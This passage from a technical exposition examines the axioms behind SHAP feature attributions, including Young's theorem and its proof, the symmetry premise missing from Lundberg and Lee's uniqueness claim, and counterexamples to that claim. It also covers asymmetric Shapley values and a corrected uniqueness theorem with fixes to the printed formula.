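Young had stated the corresponding condition for games in 1982. Let v^i(S) be player i's marginal contribution to coalition S. If S already contains i, this means v(S) − v(S \ {i}). A rule φ is strongly monotonic if, for any two games v and w with the same players,

v^i(S) ≥ w^i(S) for all S implies φ_i(v) ≥ φ_i(w).

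The two conditions agree when v(S) = f_x(S) − f_x(∅). The base value cancels in each difference, so a feature has the same marginal contributions in the game as in the model. The two lists of inequalities then differ only in their redundant entries. If z'_i = 0, then z' and z' \ i are the same vector and the 2017 inequality is 0 ≥ 0. If S does not contain i, Young's v^i(S) equals v^i(S ∪ {i}), which is already on the list. Without these entries, both lists contain the same inequalities, one for each coalition that contains i.

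The two versions of consistency differ only when the input lacks some features. The 2017 inequality covers every vector z', including those that switch on features absent from x'. The players in van Batenburg's game are only the features present, so van Batenburg checks the inequality only for coalitions of those features. More pairs of models meet this narrower condition, which makes van Batenburg's version of consistency a stronger requirement.

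The sickness score illustrates the property. Suppose a second model gives 3 instead of 5 for cough alone, with the other outputs unchanged. The fever's marginal contributions change from 5 and −3 to 5 and 2 − 3 = −1. Neither has fallen, so the fever's attribution must not fall, and its Shapley value rises from 1 to 2. The cough's marginal contributions change from 5 and −3 to 3 and −3. Neither has risen, so the cough's attribution must not rise, and its Shapley value falls from 1 to 0.

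Equal division, which gives each of M features v(N)/M, is not consistent. Suppose a third model gives 5 for fever alone, 0 for cough alone and 0 for both together. The fever's contributions are now 5 and 0, up from 5 and −3. But the total has dropped from 2 to 0, so equal division lowers the fever's attribution from 1 to 0. The Shapley value raises it from 1 to 2.5.

Consistency does not apply when a change to the model raises some of a feature's contributions and lowers others. It also does not compare two features of the same model; that comparison requires a separate axiom, such as symmetry.

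### Marginality

If two models give a feature exactly the same marginal contributions, the inequality holds in both directions. Consistency then requires both φ_i(f', x) ≥ φ_i(f, x) and φ_i(f, x) ≥ φ_i(f', x), so the two attributions are equal. This consequence is marginality:

v^i(S) = w^i(S) for all S implies φ_i(v) = φ_i(w).

Under marginality, a feature's attribution depends only on its own marginal contributions. For example, a second model gives 5 for fever alone, 9 for cough alone and 6 for both. The fever contributes 5 when it comes first and 6 − 9 = −3 when it comes second, the same contributions as in the sickness score. Every consistent method therefore gives the fever the same attribution in both models, even though the prediction triples from 2 to 6. The Shapley value gives the fever 1 in both models and raises the cough's attribution from 1 to 5. Equal division violates marginality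 because it raises the fever's attribution from 1 to 3.

Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, describe this as an independence requirement. If the other players become more productive without changing a player's own contributions, that player gets no share of the improvement.

Marginality also justifies treating a model as a game. An explanation method takes the whole model as input, so it could give different attributions to two models that produce the same game. The sickness score and the version that starts at 10 for everybody are such a pair. Their marginal contributions are identical, so a consistent method must give them the same attributions. Van Batenburg proves this before applying any theorem about games.

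Marginality is weaker than strong monotonicity. Casajus (2012), in *Topics in Cooperative Game Theory*, considers a rule that assigns each player v({i})², the square of what the player achieves alone. The rule satisfies marginality because v({i}) is the player's marginal contribution to the empty coalition. But if that contribution rises from −2 to 1 and the player's other marginal contributions stay the same, the assigned value falls from 4 to 1, which violates strong monotonicity.

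### Weaker forms of monotonicity

Game theorists had used a much more limited form of monotonicity before Young. Young credits Nimrod Megiddo with a version that compares only games that are identical except for v(N), the worth of the full coalition. If v(N) rises, no player's value may fall.

Strong monotonicity implies Megiddo's condition because a higher v(N) raises each player's contribution to the coalition of all the others and leaves the player's remaining contributions unchanged. If fever and cough together gave 4 instead of 2, each symptom would contribute −1 instead of −3 when added second, and each Shapley value would rise from 1 to 2.

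Some well-known rules do not meet even this condition, which Izquierdo and Rafels call aggregate monotonicity in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*. They recall that Megiddo found a nine-player game in which the nucleolus, the rule that makes the worst-treated coalition as well off as possible, violates it. They contrast it with coalitional monotonicity, which extends the same idea to every coalition S, so that no member of S may lose if only the worth of S rises.

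Neither of these conditions is enough to single out the Shapley value. Equal division is efficient and symmetric, and it satisfies both conditions because each player's share rises with v(N) and does not depend on the worth of any smaller coalition. It violates only strong monotonicity. Megiddo's condition does not apply when two games differ in more than v(N), so it cannot be used to carry a player's value over from a simple game to a complicated one, as Young's proof requires.

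Even coalitional monotonicity conflicts with another attractive requirement, that a rule choose from the core whenever the core is not empty. The core of a game is the set of divisions of v(N) that give every coalition at least its own worth. Young showed in 1985 that no rule meets both requirements with five or more players. Izquierdo and Rafels prove this for four or more players, and also for rules that return a set of divisions instead of one.

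The Shapley value can lie outside the core even with three players. Suppose a model outputs 1 if its first feature and at least one of the other two are present, and 0 otherwise. The only division in the core is (1, 0, 0), but the Shapley values are (⅔, ⅙, ⅙). The first two features produce an output of 1 by themselves but receive only ⅚ between them. In economics, two players in this position might leave the group and work on their own. Features cannot leave, so the conflict is less of a concern for attribution.

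### Young's theorem and its proof

According to Young's theorem, the Shapley value is the only efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic rule.

The Shapley value has the three properties. Shapley had shown that it satisfies efficiency and symmetry. It is also strongly monotonic because it is a positively weighted sum of the player's marginal contributions, so it cannot fall unless at least one of those contributions falls.

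The harder part is proving that no other rule has all three properties. In *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, Casajus and Kohl (2012) give a shorter proof than Young's from 1982, using the same ideas. Let φ be any rule with the three properties.

The first step considers the zero game, in which every coalition is worth 0. All players make the same marginal contributions, so symmetry gives them equal values. By efficiency these values add up to 0, so each player gets 0.

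Step 2 uses symmetry, through step 1, to show that a null player's value is 0. A null player's marginal contributions are all zero, as in the zero game. By marginality, the player's value is the same as in the zero game, which is 0.

Step 3 splits the game into simple games and uses no axiom. The sickness score is the sum of three simple games with coefficients 5, 5 and −8. In the same way, any game is a sum of terms c_R · u_R, one for each non-empty coalition R. The simple game u_R is worth 1 to every coalition that contains all of R and 0 to every other coalition. Each coefficient c_R is v(R) minus the coefficients of all smaller coalitions inside R, so the coefficients can be computed in order of coalition size, starting with single players. Player i's marginal contributions depend only on the terms whose R contains i, because adding i to a coalition cannot change the value of u_R if i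 is not in R.

Step 4 uses symmetry and induction on the number of non-zero terms. A game with no such terms is the zero game, where φ agrees with the Shapley value by step 1. Suppose that φ agrees with the Shapley value on every game with at most k non-zero terms, and let v have k + 1.

The first case is a player i who is missing from at least one term. Deleting every term that does not involve i leaves i's marginal contributions unchanged, so by marginality φ_i does not change. The Shapley value also satisfies marginality, so i's Shapley value does not change either. The two values are equal in the reduced game, which has at most k terms, so they are also equal in v.

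Any remaining players belong to every term. They all make the same marginal contributions, so symmetry gives them equal values. By efficiency, these values add up to v(N) minus the total value of the players already dealt with. The Shapley value divides the same remainder in the same way, so φ agrees with it for every player in v. Starting from games with no terms, induction on the number of terms extends this agreement to all games.

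Step 2 is a special case of step 4, because no term involves a null player, so deleting the terms that do not involve that player deletes all of them. Young proves step 2 separately and uses it later in the proof.

### The induction with numbers

Pintér (2015), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, uses a three-player game whose players we can call fever, cough and headache. The score is 0 for any symptom alone, 3 for fever and cough, 1 for fever and headache, 2 for cough and headache, and 3 for all three. The coefficients are 3, 1 and 2 for the three pairs, in that order, and 3 − 3 − 1 − 2 = −3 for the full set.

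The induction builds up to this game from games with fewer terms. In the table, FC is the term for fever and cough, FH for fever and headache, CH for cough and headache, and FCH for all three.

| Terms in the game | Fever | Cough | Headache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCH | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| FC, FCH | ½ | ½ | −1 | 0 |
| FH, FCH | −½ | −1 | −½ | −2 |
| CH, FCH | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| FC, FH, FCH | 1 | ½ | −½ | 1 |
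| FC, CH, FCH | ½ | 1½ | 0 | 2 |
| FH, CH, FCH | −½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| FC, FH, CH, FCH | 1 | 1½ | ½ | 3 |

In the first row, all three symptoms are interchangeable, so each gets a third of −3, which is −1. The second row adds the term FC, which doesn't include headache, so headache keeps its −1. The total is now 3 − 3 = 0, which leaves 1 for fever and cough. They both belong to both terms, so they get ½ each. The next two rows work in the same way.

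The game with FC, FH and FCH has a total of 3 + 1 − 3 = 1. Cough is missing from FH, so it gets the same ½ as in the game without FH, which is in the second row. Headache is missing from FC, so it gets the same −½ as in the game without FC. Only fever belongs to all three terms, so efficiency gives it the rest, 1 − ½ + ½ = 1.

No symptom belongs to all four terms of the full game, so marginality alone gives every value in the last row. Cough, for example, is missing only from FH, and it gets 1½ in the game without that term. With or without FH, cough adds 0 when it comes first, 3 after fever, 2 after headache and 2 after both, so its value in the full game is also 1½. The values in the last row are the Shapley values, and they add up to 3 as efficiency requires.

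Symmetry enters this calculation directly only in the first four rows, but the other four depend on them.

### Pintér's chain of games

Pintér's own proof makes the players interchangeable one at a time instead of deleting terms. To find the value for cough, change the score for fever and headache from 1 to 2 and the score for all three from 3 to 4. Cough's marginal contributions are still 0, 3, 2 and 2, so by marginality its value does not change. Fever and cough are now interchangeable.

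The second change sets the score for every pair of symptoms to 2 and the score for all three to 3. Headache's marginal contributions stay at 0 when it comes first, 2 after either of the others and 1 after both. All the symptoms are now interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 1.

We can now work backwards. By marginality, headache also gets 1 in the middle game, where the total is 4. Fever and cough split the other 3 equally, so each gets 1½. Cough therefore gets 1½ in the original game too, which matches the table. With M players, the chain takes M − 1 such changes to make all the players interchangeable.

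In this proof, symmetry means that players with equal marginal contributions receive equal values. Young's 1982 definition instead requires that if one renames the players, their values move with the names. This implies the equal-values condition, because swapping two players with the same marginal contributions leaves the game unchanged. Pintér accordingly treats Young's definition as the stronger one, and van Batenburg proves that the two are equivalent for strongly monotonic rules.

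### Which games the theorem covers

Young's 1982 paper considers only superadditive games, in which two coalitions with no members in common are worth at least as much together as separately: v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T). This assumption is natural for people who can choose whether to cooperate, but poor for machine-learning models, where features often overlap or work against each other. Lundberg and Lee's own example, the sickness score, violates it because 5 + 5 is more than 2, so the 1982 theorem, read literally, does not cover that example.

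The restriction also makes the proof harder, because every intermediate game has to be superadditive, and deleting a term can break this property. For example, the model that requires its first feature and at least one of the other two has terms of 1 for the first and second features, 1 for the first and third, and −1 for all three. Deleting the only term that does not involve the second feature, to find that feature's value, leaves a game in which the first two features are worth 1 together and the third is worth 0 alone, but all three together are worth 0. This game is not superadditive, although the original was.

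Young avoided this by writing each game as a symmetric game minus positive multiples of simple games u_R, and counting only the subtracted terms. Deleting a subtracted term adds a positive multiple of u_R, which keeps a superadditive game superadditive. The induction then starts from symmetric games, in which each of the n players gets v(N)/n, instead of from the zero game.

The restriction does not affect the 2017 theorem, because Lundberg and Lee cite Young's 1985 article. Pintér notes that this later version covers all games and also holds for superadditive games. Pintér's method extends the result to several other classes, including monotone games, in which adding players to a coalition never lowers its worth.

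Each class of games needs its own uniqueness proof, because a smaller class contains fewer games to compare. Pintér points out that Shapley's original axioms determine the Shapley value on the class of monotone games but not on the class of strictly monotone games, where adding a player to a coalition must increase its worth.

For attribution, the class of games depends on which models one allows. Van Batenburg shows that every game among the present features comes from some model, provided that h_x maps different coalitions to different inputs and any function can count as a model. Requiring consistency only for a narrower family, such as models in which an extra symptom never lowers the score, would require a version of Young's theorem for that family. Pintér's result for monotone games covers the symptom example.

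Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, went much further by showing that the axioms determine a game's Shapley value even if they are imposed only on games built by adding and subtracting its subgames (the game restricted to some of its players). Neyman's axioms are efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom, and either additivity or "strong positivity". Pintér reports the result as one about strong monotonicity. A user who cares about a single model therefore need not accept the axioms for every conceivable model, but still has to accept them for some games other than the one under study.

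### Two axioms that become consequences

Young kept two of Shapley's four axioms, efficiency and symmetry, and replaced the null-player axiom and additivity with strong monotonicity. The null-player axiom then follows in step 2. Additivity follows at the end, because the only rule that satisfies Young's axioms is the Shapley value, which is additive.

Additivity is the harder of these two axioms to defend as a principle of fairness, because players in one game may have no reason to care how a rule would treat them in the sum of that game and another. Basteck and Huettner call it "a desirable technical property" with arguably less normative appeal than the other three axioms. With Young's theorem, one can defend the Shapley value without assuming additivity.

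Deriving the null-player axiom requires efficiency and symmetry as well as marginality. Casajus shows this with a rule that gives each player the Shapley value plus 1. The rule satisfies marginality, since each player's payoff still depends only on that player's own marginal contributions, but it gives a null player 1 rather than 0.

At the end of the 1982 paper, Young remarks that the proof requires only marginality. This is true of the four steps above, which compare a player's payoffs in two games only when the player's contributions are the same in both. Efficiency, symmetry and marginality therefore determine the Shapley value, and strong monotonicity follows from them. The rule that assigns each player i the value v({i})² is symmetric and satisfies marginality, so only efficiency excludes it.

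Young also observes that Shapley's axioms already imply marginality. If a player has the same marginal contributions in v and in w, the player is a null player in the difference v − w and gets 0 there, so by additivity the player's values in v and w are equal. Marginality does not imply additivity, however. When the sickness score is added to itself, the fever alone gives 10, and the squared rule gives 100 instead of 25 + 25 = 50.

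Young considers marginality much weaker than the null-player axiom and linearity together, and only slightly stronger than the null-player axiom alone. Another of Casajus's rules satisfies the null-player axiom but violates marginality. It gives each player i the amount v({i}) · v(N), so null players get nothing. In the sickness score the fever gets 5 · 2 = 10, but in the model with outputs 5, 9 and 6 it gets 5 · 6 = 30, although its marginal contributions are the same.

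None of the three remaining premises is redundant, because for each one Casajus and Kohl give a rule that violates it and satisfies the other two. Equal division violates only marginality, and a rule that pays everyone zero violates only efficiency. A weighted form of the Shapley value violates only symmetry, the axiom that Lundberg and Lee left out.

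## Symmetry, the premise left out

Lundberg and Lee originally included symmetry. Their 2016 workshop paper gave the three axioms of Young's theorem, which are efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity (later called "consistency"). They wrote that breaking any of them would lead to "potentially confusing behavior".

A year later, Lundberg and Lee dropped symmetry. They described Young's theorem as resting on two axioms similar to local accuracy and consistency, plus "a final property that we show to be redundant in this setting". In the paper's supplement, they tried to derive that property, symmetry, from consistency.

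In the conference proceedings, Lundberg and Lee repeat the redundancy claim from the preprint, but they add a condition to local accuracy. The constant φ_0 must equal f(h_x(0)), the output with every feature switched off. This excludes the trivial explanation that puts the whole prediction into φ_0. The counterexamples below all keep φ_0 at the base value so that they apply to both versions of the theorem.

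### Swapping two names

Two readers independently traced the mistake to equation 9 of the supplement, where Lundberg and Lee swap two features i and j that make the same marginal contributions and conclude that their attributions must be equal. Aaron Fisher described the mistake in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, an undated comment whose latest references are from 2020, and thanked Lundberg for his help with the comment. Van Batenburg described it in a bachelor's thesis dated October 2025.

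Consistency alone doesn't imply that fever and cough get equal attributions in the sickness score, because it never compares two features of the same model. Suppose we swap their names. The model stays the same because the two symptoms are interchangeable, so consistency requires fever's attribution to be the same before and after the swap, which is trivially true. To conclude that the two attributions are equal, we also have to assume that attributions move with the names, so that fever now gets what cough had before.

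This extra assumption is anonymity, the renaming condition from Young's 1982 paper. Fisher points out that it is stronger than symmetry. For example, a rule could use the Shapley value whenever the two symptoms are interchangeable, and otherwise give the fever what it adds on its own and the cough the rest. This rule satisfies symmetry but not anonymity. If fever alone gives 5, cough alone gives 3 and both together give 2, the rule attributes 5 to the fever and −3 to the cough. When the names are swapped, anonymity requires −3 for the fever and 5 for the cough, but the rule gives 3 and −1.

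Consistency does exclude this particular rule. The fever's marginal contributions are 5 and −3 in both the sickness score and the earlier model with outputs 5, 9 and 6, yet the rule gives the fever 1 in the first and 5 in the second. For consistent rules, anonymity and symmetry are equivalent, so adding either would repair the theorem. Neither follows from the properties on the 2017 list.

### One fixed order

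The simplest counterexample always lets the fever join before the cough. The fever then gets 5 and the cough gets −3, and the rule has all three properties:

- Local accuracy: 0 + 5 − 3 = 2, and any other order gives the same total.
- Missingness: the order includes only the features present in x', and absent features get 0.
- Consistency: each attribution is a single marginal contribution, so it cannot fall unless that contribution falls.

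The rule violates symmetry because the two symptoms make the same marginal contributions but get different attributions. Letting the cough join first gives attributions of −3 and 5. These also satisfy the three properties, as do the Shapley values of 1 and 1.

Van Batenburg constructs a similar rule that starts from the full input, removes the present features one at a time and credits each with the resulting fall in the output. The test case is a model that outputs 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either alone and 3 with both. Removing the first feature lowers the output from 3 to 1, and removing the second lowers it from 1 to 0. The attributions are therefore 2 and 1, whereas the Shapley values are 1½ each. The rule also satisfies van Batenburg's stricter version of consistency, since it uses only coalitions of features that are present.

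### Any weighting of the orders

One can also mix several orders. Give each order π a weight w(π), with no weight negative and a total of 1, and average each feature's marginal contributions with those weights:

φ_i = Σ_π w(π) · (v(P_i(π) ∪ {i}) − v(P_i(π)))

Here P_i(π) is the set of features that come before i in the order π. Game theorists call the results random-order values. The Shapley value gives all M! orders the same weight, and a fixed-order rule gives one order a weight of 1.

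Fisher proves that every such weighting satisfies local accuracy and consistency. Under any single order, the attributions add up to the prediction minus the base value, so their weighted averages have the same sum. If a feature's marginal contributions are at least as large in one model as in another, its attribution under each order is also at least as large, and averaging with non-negative weights preserves the inequality. Missingness holds as before, since the orders contain only the features present.

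For the sickness score, let p be the weight on the order with the fever first. The fever gets 5p − 3(1 − p) = 8p − 3, and the cough gets 5 − 8p. Equal weights give each symptom 1, and p = ¾ gives the fever 3 and the cough −1. Depending on p, the fever's attribution can be anything from −3 to 5.

Fisher's COVID-19 example, described earlier, shows the effect with three features. Their attributions must add up to 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. The fever adds 0.10 when it is the first finding, raising the probability from 0.10 to 0.20. It adds only 0.03 after the positive swab, because the swab alone raises the probability to 0.96.

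| Orders with positive weight (equal within each row) | No cough | Fever | Swab | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two with the swab last | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| All six (Shapley value) | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| The two with the swab first | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

No two of these findings make the same marginal contributions, so symmetry does not restrict this prediction directly. Symmetry excludes the top and bottom rows only because their weights would give interchangeable findings unequal attributions in some other model.

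### Constants that cancel

Fisher leaves open whether every rule with the three properties is a weighting of orders, and some are not. One counterexample starts from the Shapley values for a patient with both symptoms and, in every model, adds 10 to the fever's value and subtracts 10 from the cough's. For the sickness score, the values become 11 and −9. The constants cancel in the sum, so local accuracy still holds. They are the same in every model, so they don't affect comparisons between models, and consistency holds too. Missingness holds as long as constants are added only to features that are present.

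No weighting of orders produces 11 and −9, because a weighted average of the fever's marginal contributions must lie between −3 and 5. The rule even gives nonzero attributions to features that have no effect. If a model outputs 2 whatever the symptoms, its base value is 2 and the attributions are 10 and −10.

Adding constants that sum to zero to the Shapley values can produce any split that preserves the total. For example, adding 99 and −99 to Shapley values of 1 and 1 gives 100 and −98, the same absurd division that local accuracy alone permits. Consistency therefore restricts only how attributions change from one model to another, and for a single prediction it rules out nothing that local accuracy and missingness allow. Young's proof avoids this problem by using symmetry in its first step.

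### Rules that give null players nothing

Many readers already take missingness to mean the null-player axiom, so it is worth checking whether adding that axiom would leave only weighted orders. For two features, we can derive every possible rule. Write v(1) and v(2) for the worth of each feature alone and v(12) for the worth of both. The interaction between them is

d = v(12) − v(1) − v(2)

which is −8 in the sickness score. The first feature's marginal contributions are v(1) and v(1) + d, and the second's are v(2) and v(2) + d.

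Consistency implies marginality, so φ_1 can depend only on v(1) and d, and φ_2 only on v(2) and d. Local accuracy requires φ_1 + φ_2 = v(1) + v(2) + d, which we can rearrange as

φ_1 − v(1) = v(2) + d − φ_2

The left side does not involve v(2), and the right side does not involve v(1). Both sides must therefore be a function of d alone. Calling this function h gives

φ_1 = v(1) + h(d)

φ_2 = v(2) + d − h(d)

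The function h determines how much of the interaction goes to the first feature. If the first feature is a null player, v(1) and d are both 0, so it gets h(0), and the null-player axiom requires h(0) = 0. The second feature then also gets 0 whenever it is a null player.

Consistency limits the slope of h. Suppose d rises while v(1) and v(2) stay the same. Each feature then contributes more when it comes second and the same as before when it comes first, so neither attribution may fall. So h must not decrease, or φ_1 would fall, and h must not rise by more than d does, or φ_2 would fall. These two conditions are also sufficient for consistency. If m and n are the first feature's contributions when it comes first and second, then φ_1 = m + h(n − m), which cannot fall when either m or n rises. The same check works for φ_2.

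Weighted orders correspond to straight lines, h(d) = q · d, where q is the weight on the order in which the first feature comes second. The Shapley value has q = ½. But h can also be nonlinear. For example, h(d) = max(0, d) always gives the first feature the larger of its two marginal contributions and the second feature the smaller of its own.

With fever as the first feature, this rule gives 5 and −3 for the sickness score. For van Batenburg's model with outputs 1, 1 and 3, it gives 2 and 1. A weighted average over orders matches the first result only if all the weight is on the order where the first feature comes first, and matches the second only if all the weight is on the reverse order. A random-order value uses the same weights for every model, so this rule is not one, although it gives null players zero.

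The same construction works with more than two features. The rule applies to the first two, and the others are then added in a fixed order, each credited with its marginal contribution. The attributions still add up to the prediction, no feature's attribution falls when its marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, and null players still get 0.

These bent rules violate additivity. Adding the outputs of the two models above gives a model whose value is 6 with either feature alone and 5 with both. The rule attributes 6 to the first feature in this combined model, but its attributions to that feature in the separate models were 5 and 2, which sum to 7. If attributions must be linear in the game, h must be a straight line, and for two features only weighted orders remain.

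The corresponding result for any number of features comes from game theory. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) cites it as showing that only random-order values satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. In that form, the result also needs a condition that keeps the weights from being negative. The function h(d) = −d satisfies all three axioms but gives 13 and −11 for the sickness score, and no average of 5 and −3 can produce either number. Consistency supplies the condition because it does not allow h to decrease.

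### The claim in recent papers

The three-property theorem still appears without symmetry as a premise. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) uses Shapley values to measure how much vision-language models rely on the video, the question and the answer options in multiple-choice questions about videos. The paper lists Shapley's four axioms, including symmetry, but then restates the 2017 theorem with only local accuracy, missingness and consistency. The error does not affect the paper's measurements, because they are estimates of ordinary Shapley values, made with the SHAP software, and the four axioms determine those values.

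Sarpong and Commey present the three-property version as a formal result and refer to the 2017 paper for its proof. They call it the "formal sense in which SHAP unifies the additive attribution family". They require the value function to be fixed in advance and set φ_0 to the model's output at the baseline. Neither condition excludes the fixed-order rule, so the rule is a counterexample to their version too. With a single baseline input, the rule also satisfies their form of missingness, because a feature that already has its baseline value contributes nothing in any order.

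### Measurement order as a reason for unequal weights

Symmetry does not follow from the other properties, so it needs its own justification. Fisher considers it easier to justify for teams than for models. If recruiting a team member costs money, one can subtract the cost from the team's earnings, and then there is little reason to care who joined first. The cost of measuring a feature cannot be subtracted from a prediction, because the cost may be in dollars and the prediction a probability. Cheap measurements also tend to come before expensive ones, so the usual order contains information that equal weights leave out.

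Fisher gives the example of a suspected arm fracture. Doctors almost always examine the arm for pain and swelling before they order an X-ray. The examination can change the estimated probability of a fracture considerably when it comes first, but it might add nothing after an X-ray. The Shapley value weights both orders equally, so it can understate what the examination contributes in practice. Likewise, if health-care workers rarely have a swab test before a check for fever and cough, an analyst might prefer the top row of the COVID-19 table, where fever gets 0.10 instead of 0.07.

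This is a good argument for explaining how a diagnosis developed as information came in. It is weaker for a trained model that receives all its inputs at once, because the order in which staff collected them does not affect the calculation. Fisher accepts equal weights as a reasonable default in some situations, such as debugging a model, where it helps to compare several explanation methods.

### Asymmetric Shapley values and causal order

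Frye and colleagues object to symmetry because it ignores causes. They use a value function that averages the model's output over data compatible with the known features. Under this function, two features make the same marginal contributions if they carry the same information about the output, usually because each determines the other.

Suppose infection and fever always occur together in a dataset, and knowing either or both raises the predicted score by 5 points. The Shapley value gives each 2½ points. If the infection causes the fever, one might prefer to give the infection all 5 points, as happens when it is always added before the fever.

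Asymmetric Shapley values are random-order values with weights chosen to reflect causal knowledge. The "distal" version gives equal weight to all orders in which known causes come before their effects, and only to those orders. The "proximate" version does the same for orders in which effects come before their known causes. Neither requires a complete causal diagram. Both reduce to the ordinary Shapley value when there is no causal knowledge. With enough knowledge, only one order may remain.

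Frye and colleagues tested the distal version on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which included education and marital status. They then averaged the attributions over the dataset to measure how much of the model's accuracy each feature accounted for. Sex had a relatively small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, at roughly 3% of the accuracy.

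The results differ because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which help to predict income. Sex is a strong predictor by itself but adds little once those features are known. Both results describe the same model and data, so a claim about how much sex matters to the predictions is incomplete without the weights.

Frye and colleagues use a variant of the proximate version to test for discrimination. Their criterion allows a sensitive attribute such as gender to influence a prediction only through certain accepted "resolving variables". Placing those variables first gives the sensitive attribute credit only for what it adds once they are known.

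However, putting a cause first does not always give it more credit. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) shows that the result depends on how the features interact. In the notation above, the feature placed first gets v(1) and the other gets v(2) + d. If the features carry overlapping information, d is negative and the later feature loses the overlap, as intended. If they are more informative together than separately, d is positive and the later feature gets the whole surplus.

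Kelen and colleagues measure a feature's credit by how much knowing it reduces the variance of the quantity being predicted. Their clearest example is the product T = X_1 · X_2 of two independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Knowing X_1 alone does not help predict T, because the average of T is 0 whatever X_1 is. If X_1 is considered first, X_2 gets all the credit, although the two variables play identical roles.

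They also give a case with a causal link. Let X_2 = X_1 + 2Y, where Y is an independent normal variable, and let T = (X_1 + X_2)². X_1 is a cause of X_2, so the distal version puts it first. Substituting for X_2 gives T = (2X_1 + 2Y)², which has a variance of 128. Knowing X_1 removes 32 of this and then learning X_2 removes the other 96, so the root cause gets a quarter of the credit and the more immediate cause gets three quarters.

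Kelen and colleagues conclude that asymmetric values are not always reliable for finding root causes. They recommend using these values with generalized additive models, which in the simplest case add up a separate function of each feature, and they prove a sufficient condition for the values to behave as intended with such models. The bent rule described earlier would favour the same feature whether d is positive or negative, but it violates additivity.

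These results favour symmetry as the default. Unequal weights need a reason from outside the model, and even weights chosen for a sound reason, such as the direction of cause and effect, can credit the wrong feature. Without a reason, the split would depend on something arbitrary, such as the order of the columns in a spreadsheet. If weights could be chosen freely, someone with a stake in the result could also present the fever as anything from a strong positive influence on the sickness score to a negative one. An analyst who has good reason to use unequal weights should therefore report them with the attributions, just as one reports the base value.

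## The corrected theorem and what it assumes about removing features

The uniqueness theorem becomes correct once symmetry joins the premises and the other properties take proper account of absent features. Van Batenburg proves such a version as Theorem 23 of the thesis. It assumes a mapping h_x that assigns a different model input to each coalition and assigns the original input x to x'. Given this mapping, only one explanation has all of these properties:

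- Local accuracy: the attributions add up to f(x) − f_x(∅).
- Missingness: a feature marked 0 in x' gets attribution 0.
- Restricted symmetry: two present features get the same attribution if they make the same marginal contributions to every coalition of the other present features.
- Restricted consistency: if a present feature's marginal contributions to coalitions of present features are at least as large in one model as in another, then so is its attribution.

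"Restricted" means that absent features stay switched off in every comparison. Van Batenburg argues that if absent features are not supposed to matter, neither should the model's outputs with them switched on. For symmetry, the restriction is also logically necessary, because the unrestricted condition conflicts with missingness.

Let A be the set of present features. The attribution of a present feature i is then

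φ_i = Σ_S w(S) · (f_x(S) − f_x(S \ {i})), where w(S) = (|S| − 1)! (|A| − |S|)! / |A|!

The sum runs over all coalitions S of present features that contain i. For the patient with both symptoms, every weight is ½ and both attributions are 1. For a patient with only a fever, A has one member, so the only weight is 1 and the fever's attribution is 5.

### How the proof uses Young's theorem

Young's theorem is about rules for dividing a game's payoff among its players, whereas an explanation method takes a model as input, so the proof has to turn models into games and games into models. Turning a model into a game is easy because it uses the same construction as before, with only the present features as players.

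Van Batenburg turns a game v into a model that outputs v(S) at the input that h_x assigns to S, and 0 at every other input. This requires each coalition to have its own input, because if two coalitions of different worth shared an input, the model would have to give two outputs there.

Restricted consistency then implies that two models with the same game get the same attributions. An explanation method with this property therefore also defines a rule for games, in which the players' values are the attributions the method gives for the model built from the game. Local accuracy and missingness make this rule efficient, restricted consistency makes it strongly monotonic, and restricted symmetry makes it symmetric. By Young's theorem, the rule must be the Shapley value. Missingness sets the attributions of absent features to zero.

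### Two errors in the printed formula

Lundberg and Lee's own formula, number 8 in the 2017 paper, differs from the corrected one in its weights. It sums over all vectors z' whose ones are among the ones of x', and gives each the weight

|z'|! (M − |z'| − 1)! / M!

where |z'| is the number of ones in z'. These are the usual Shapley weights for a coalition that feature i is about to join. But the formula multiplies them by f_x(z') − f_x(z' \ i), in which z' already contains i, so |z'| is too large by one. If every feature is present, the full coalition has |z'| = M and its weight contains the factor (−1)!, which is undefined. The printed formula therefore gives no answer for the patient with both symptoms.

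The other error is that M also counts absent features. Van Batenburg's case with two of three features present shows the effect of each error. Each present feature has two marginal contributions, both equal to 1, so its attribution is the sum of their weights.

| Weights | Feature alone | Both present features | Attribution of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 1/6 | 1/3 | ½ |
| Only the coalition size corrected | 1/3 | 1/6 | ½ |
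| Only M corrected | ½ | Undefined | Undefined |
| Both corrected | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Both errors are in the notation and don't affect the idea of the Shapley value. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* avoids them by treating every feature as present and averaging over orderings of the features.

### The premises and what happens without them

Besides the three properties that Lundberg and Lee named, the theorem needs four premises:

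- A fixed base value. If φ_0 can be anything, an explanation can put the whole prediction into the constant.
- A fixed value function. Everybody must agree on f_x(S) for every coalition S.
- Symmetry among the present features.
- Enough models to produce every game. The proof carries a feature's attribution from one model to another, so the models in between must exist. Theorem 23 ensures this by allowing any function as a model.

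The number of models matters because consistency compares one model with another. Suppose the only model allowed gives 5 for fever alone, 3 for cough alone and 2 for both. Consistency then rules nothing out, and symmetry does not apply because the symptoms are not interchangeable, so any two numbers that add up to 2 satisfy all the properties.

Each of the named properties is also necessary, because for each one there is a rule that violates it and satisfies the rest.

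| Rule | Patient | Fever, cough | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each present feature gets what it adds to all the others | Both symptoms | −3, −3 | Local accuracy |
| The present features join in a fixed order, fever first | Both symptoms | 5, −3 | Symmetry |
| The present features share the total equally | Both symptoms | 1, 1 | Consistency |
| An absent cough gets 7 at the fever's expense | Fever only | −2, 7 | Missingness |

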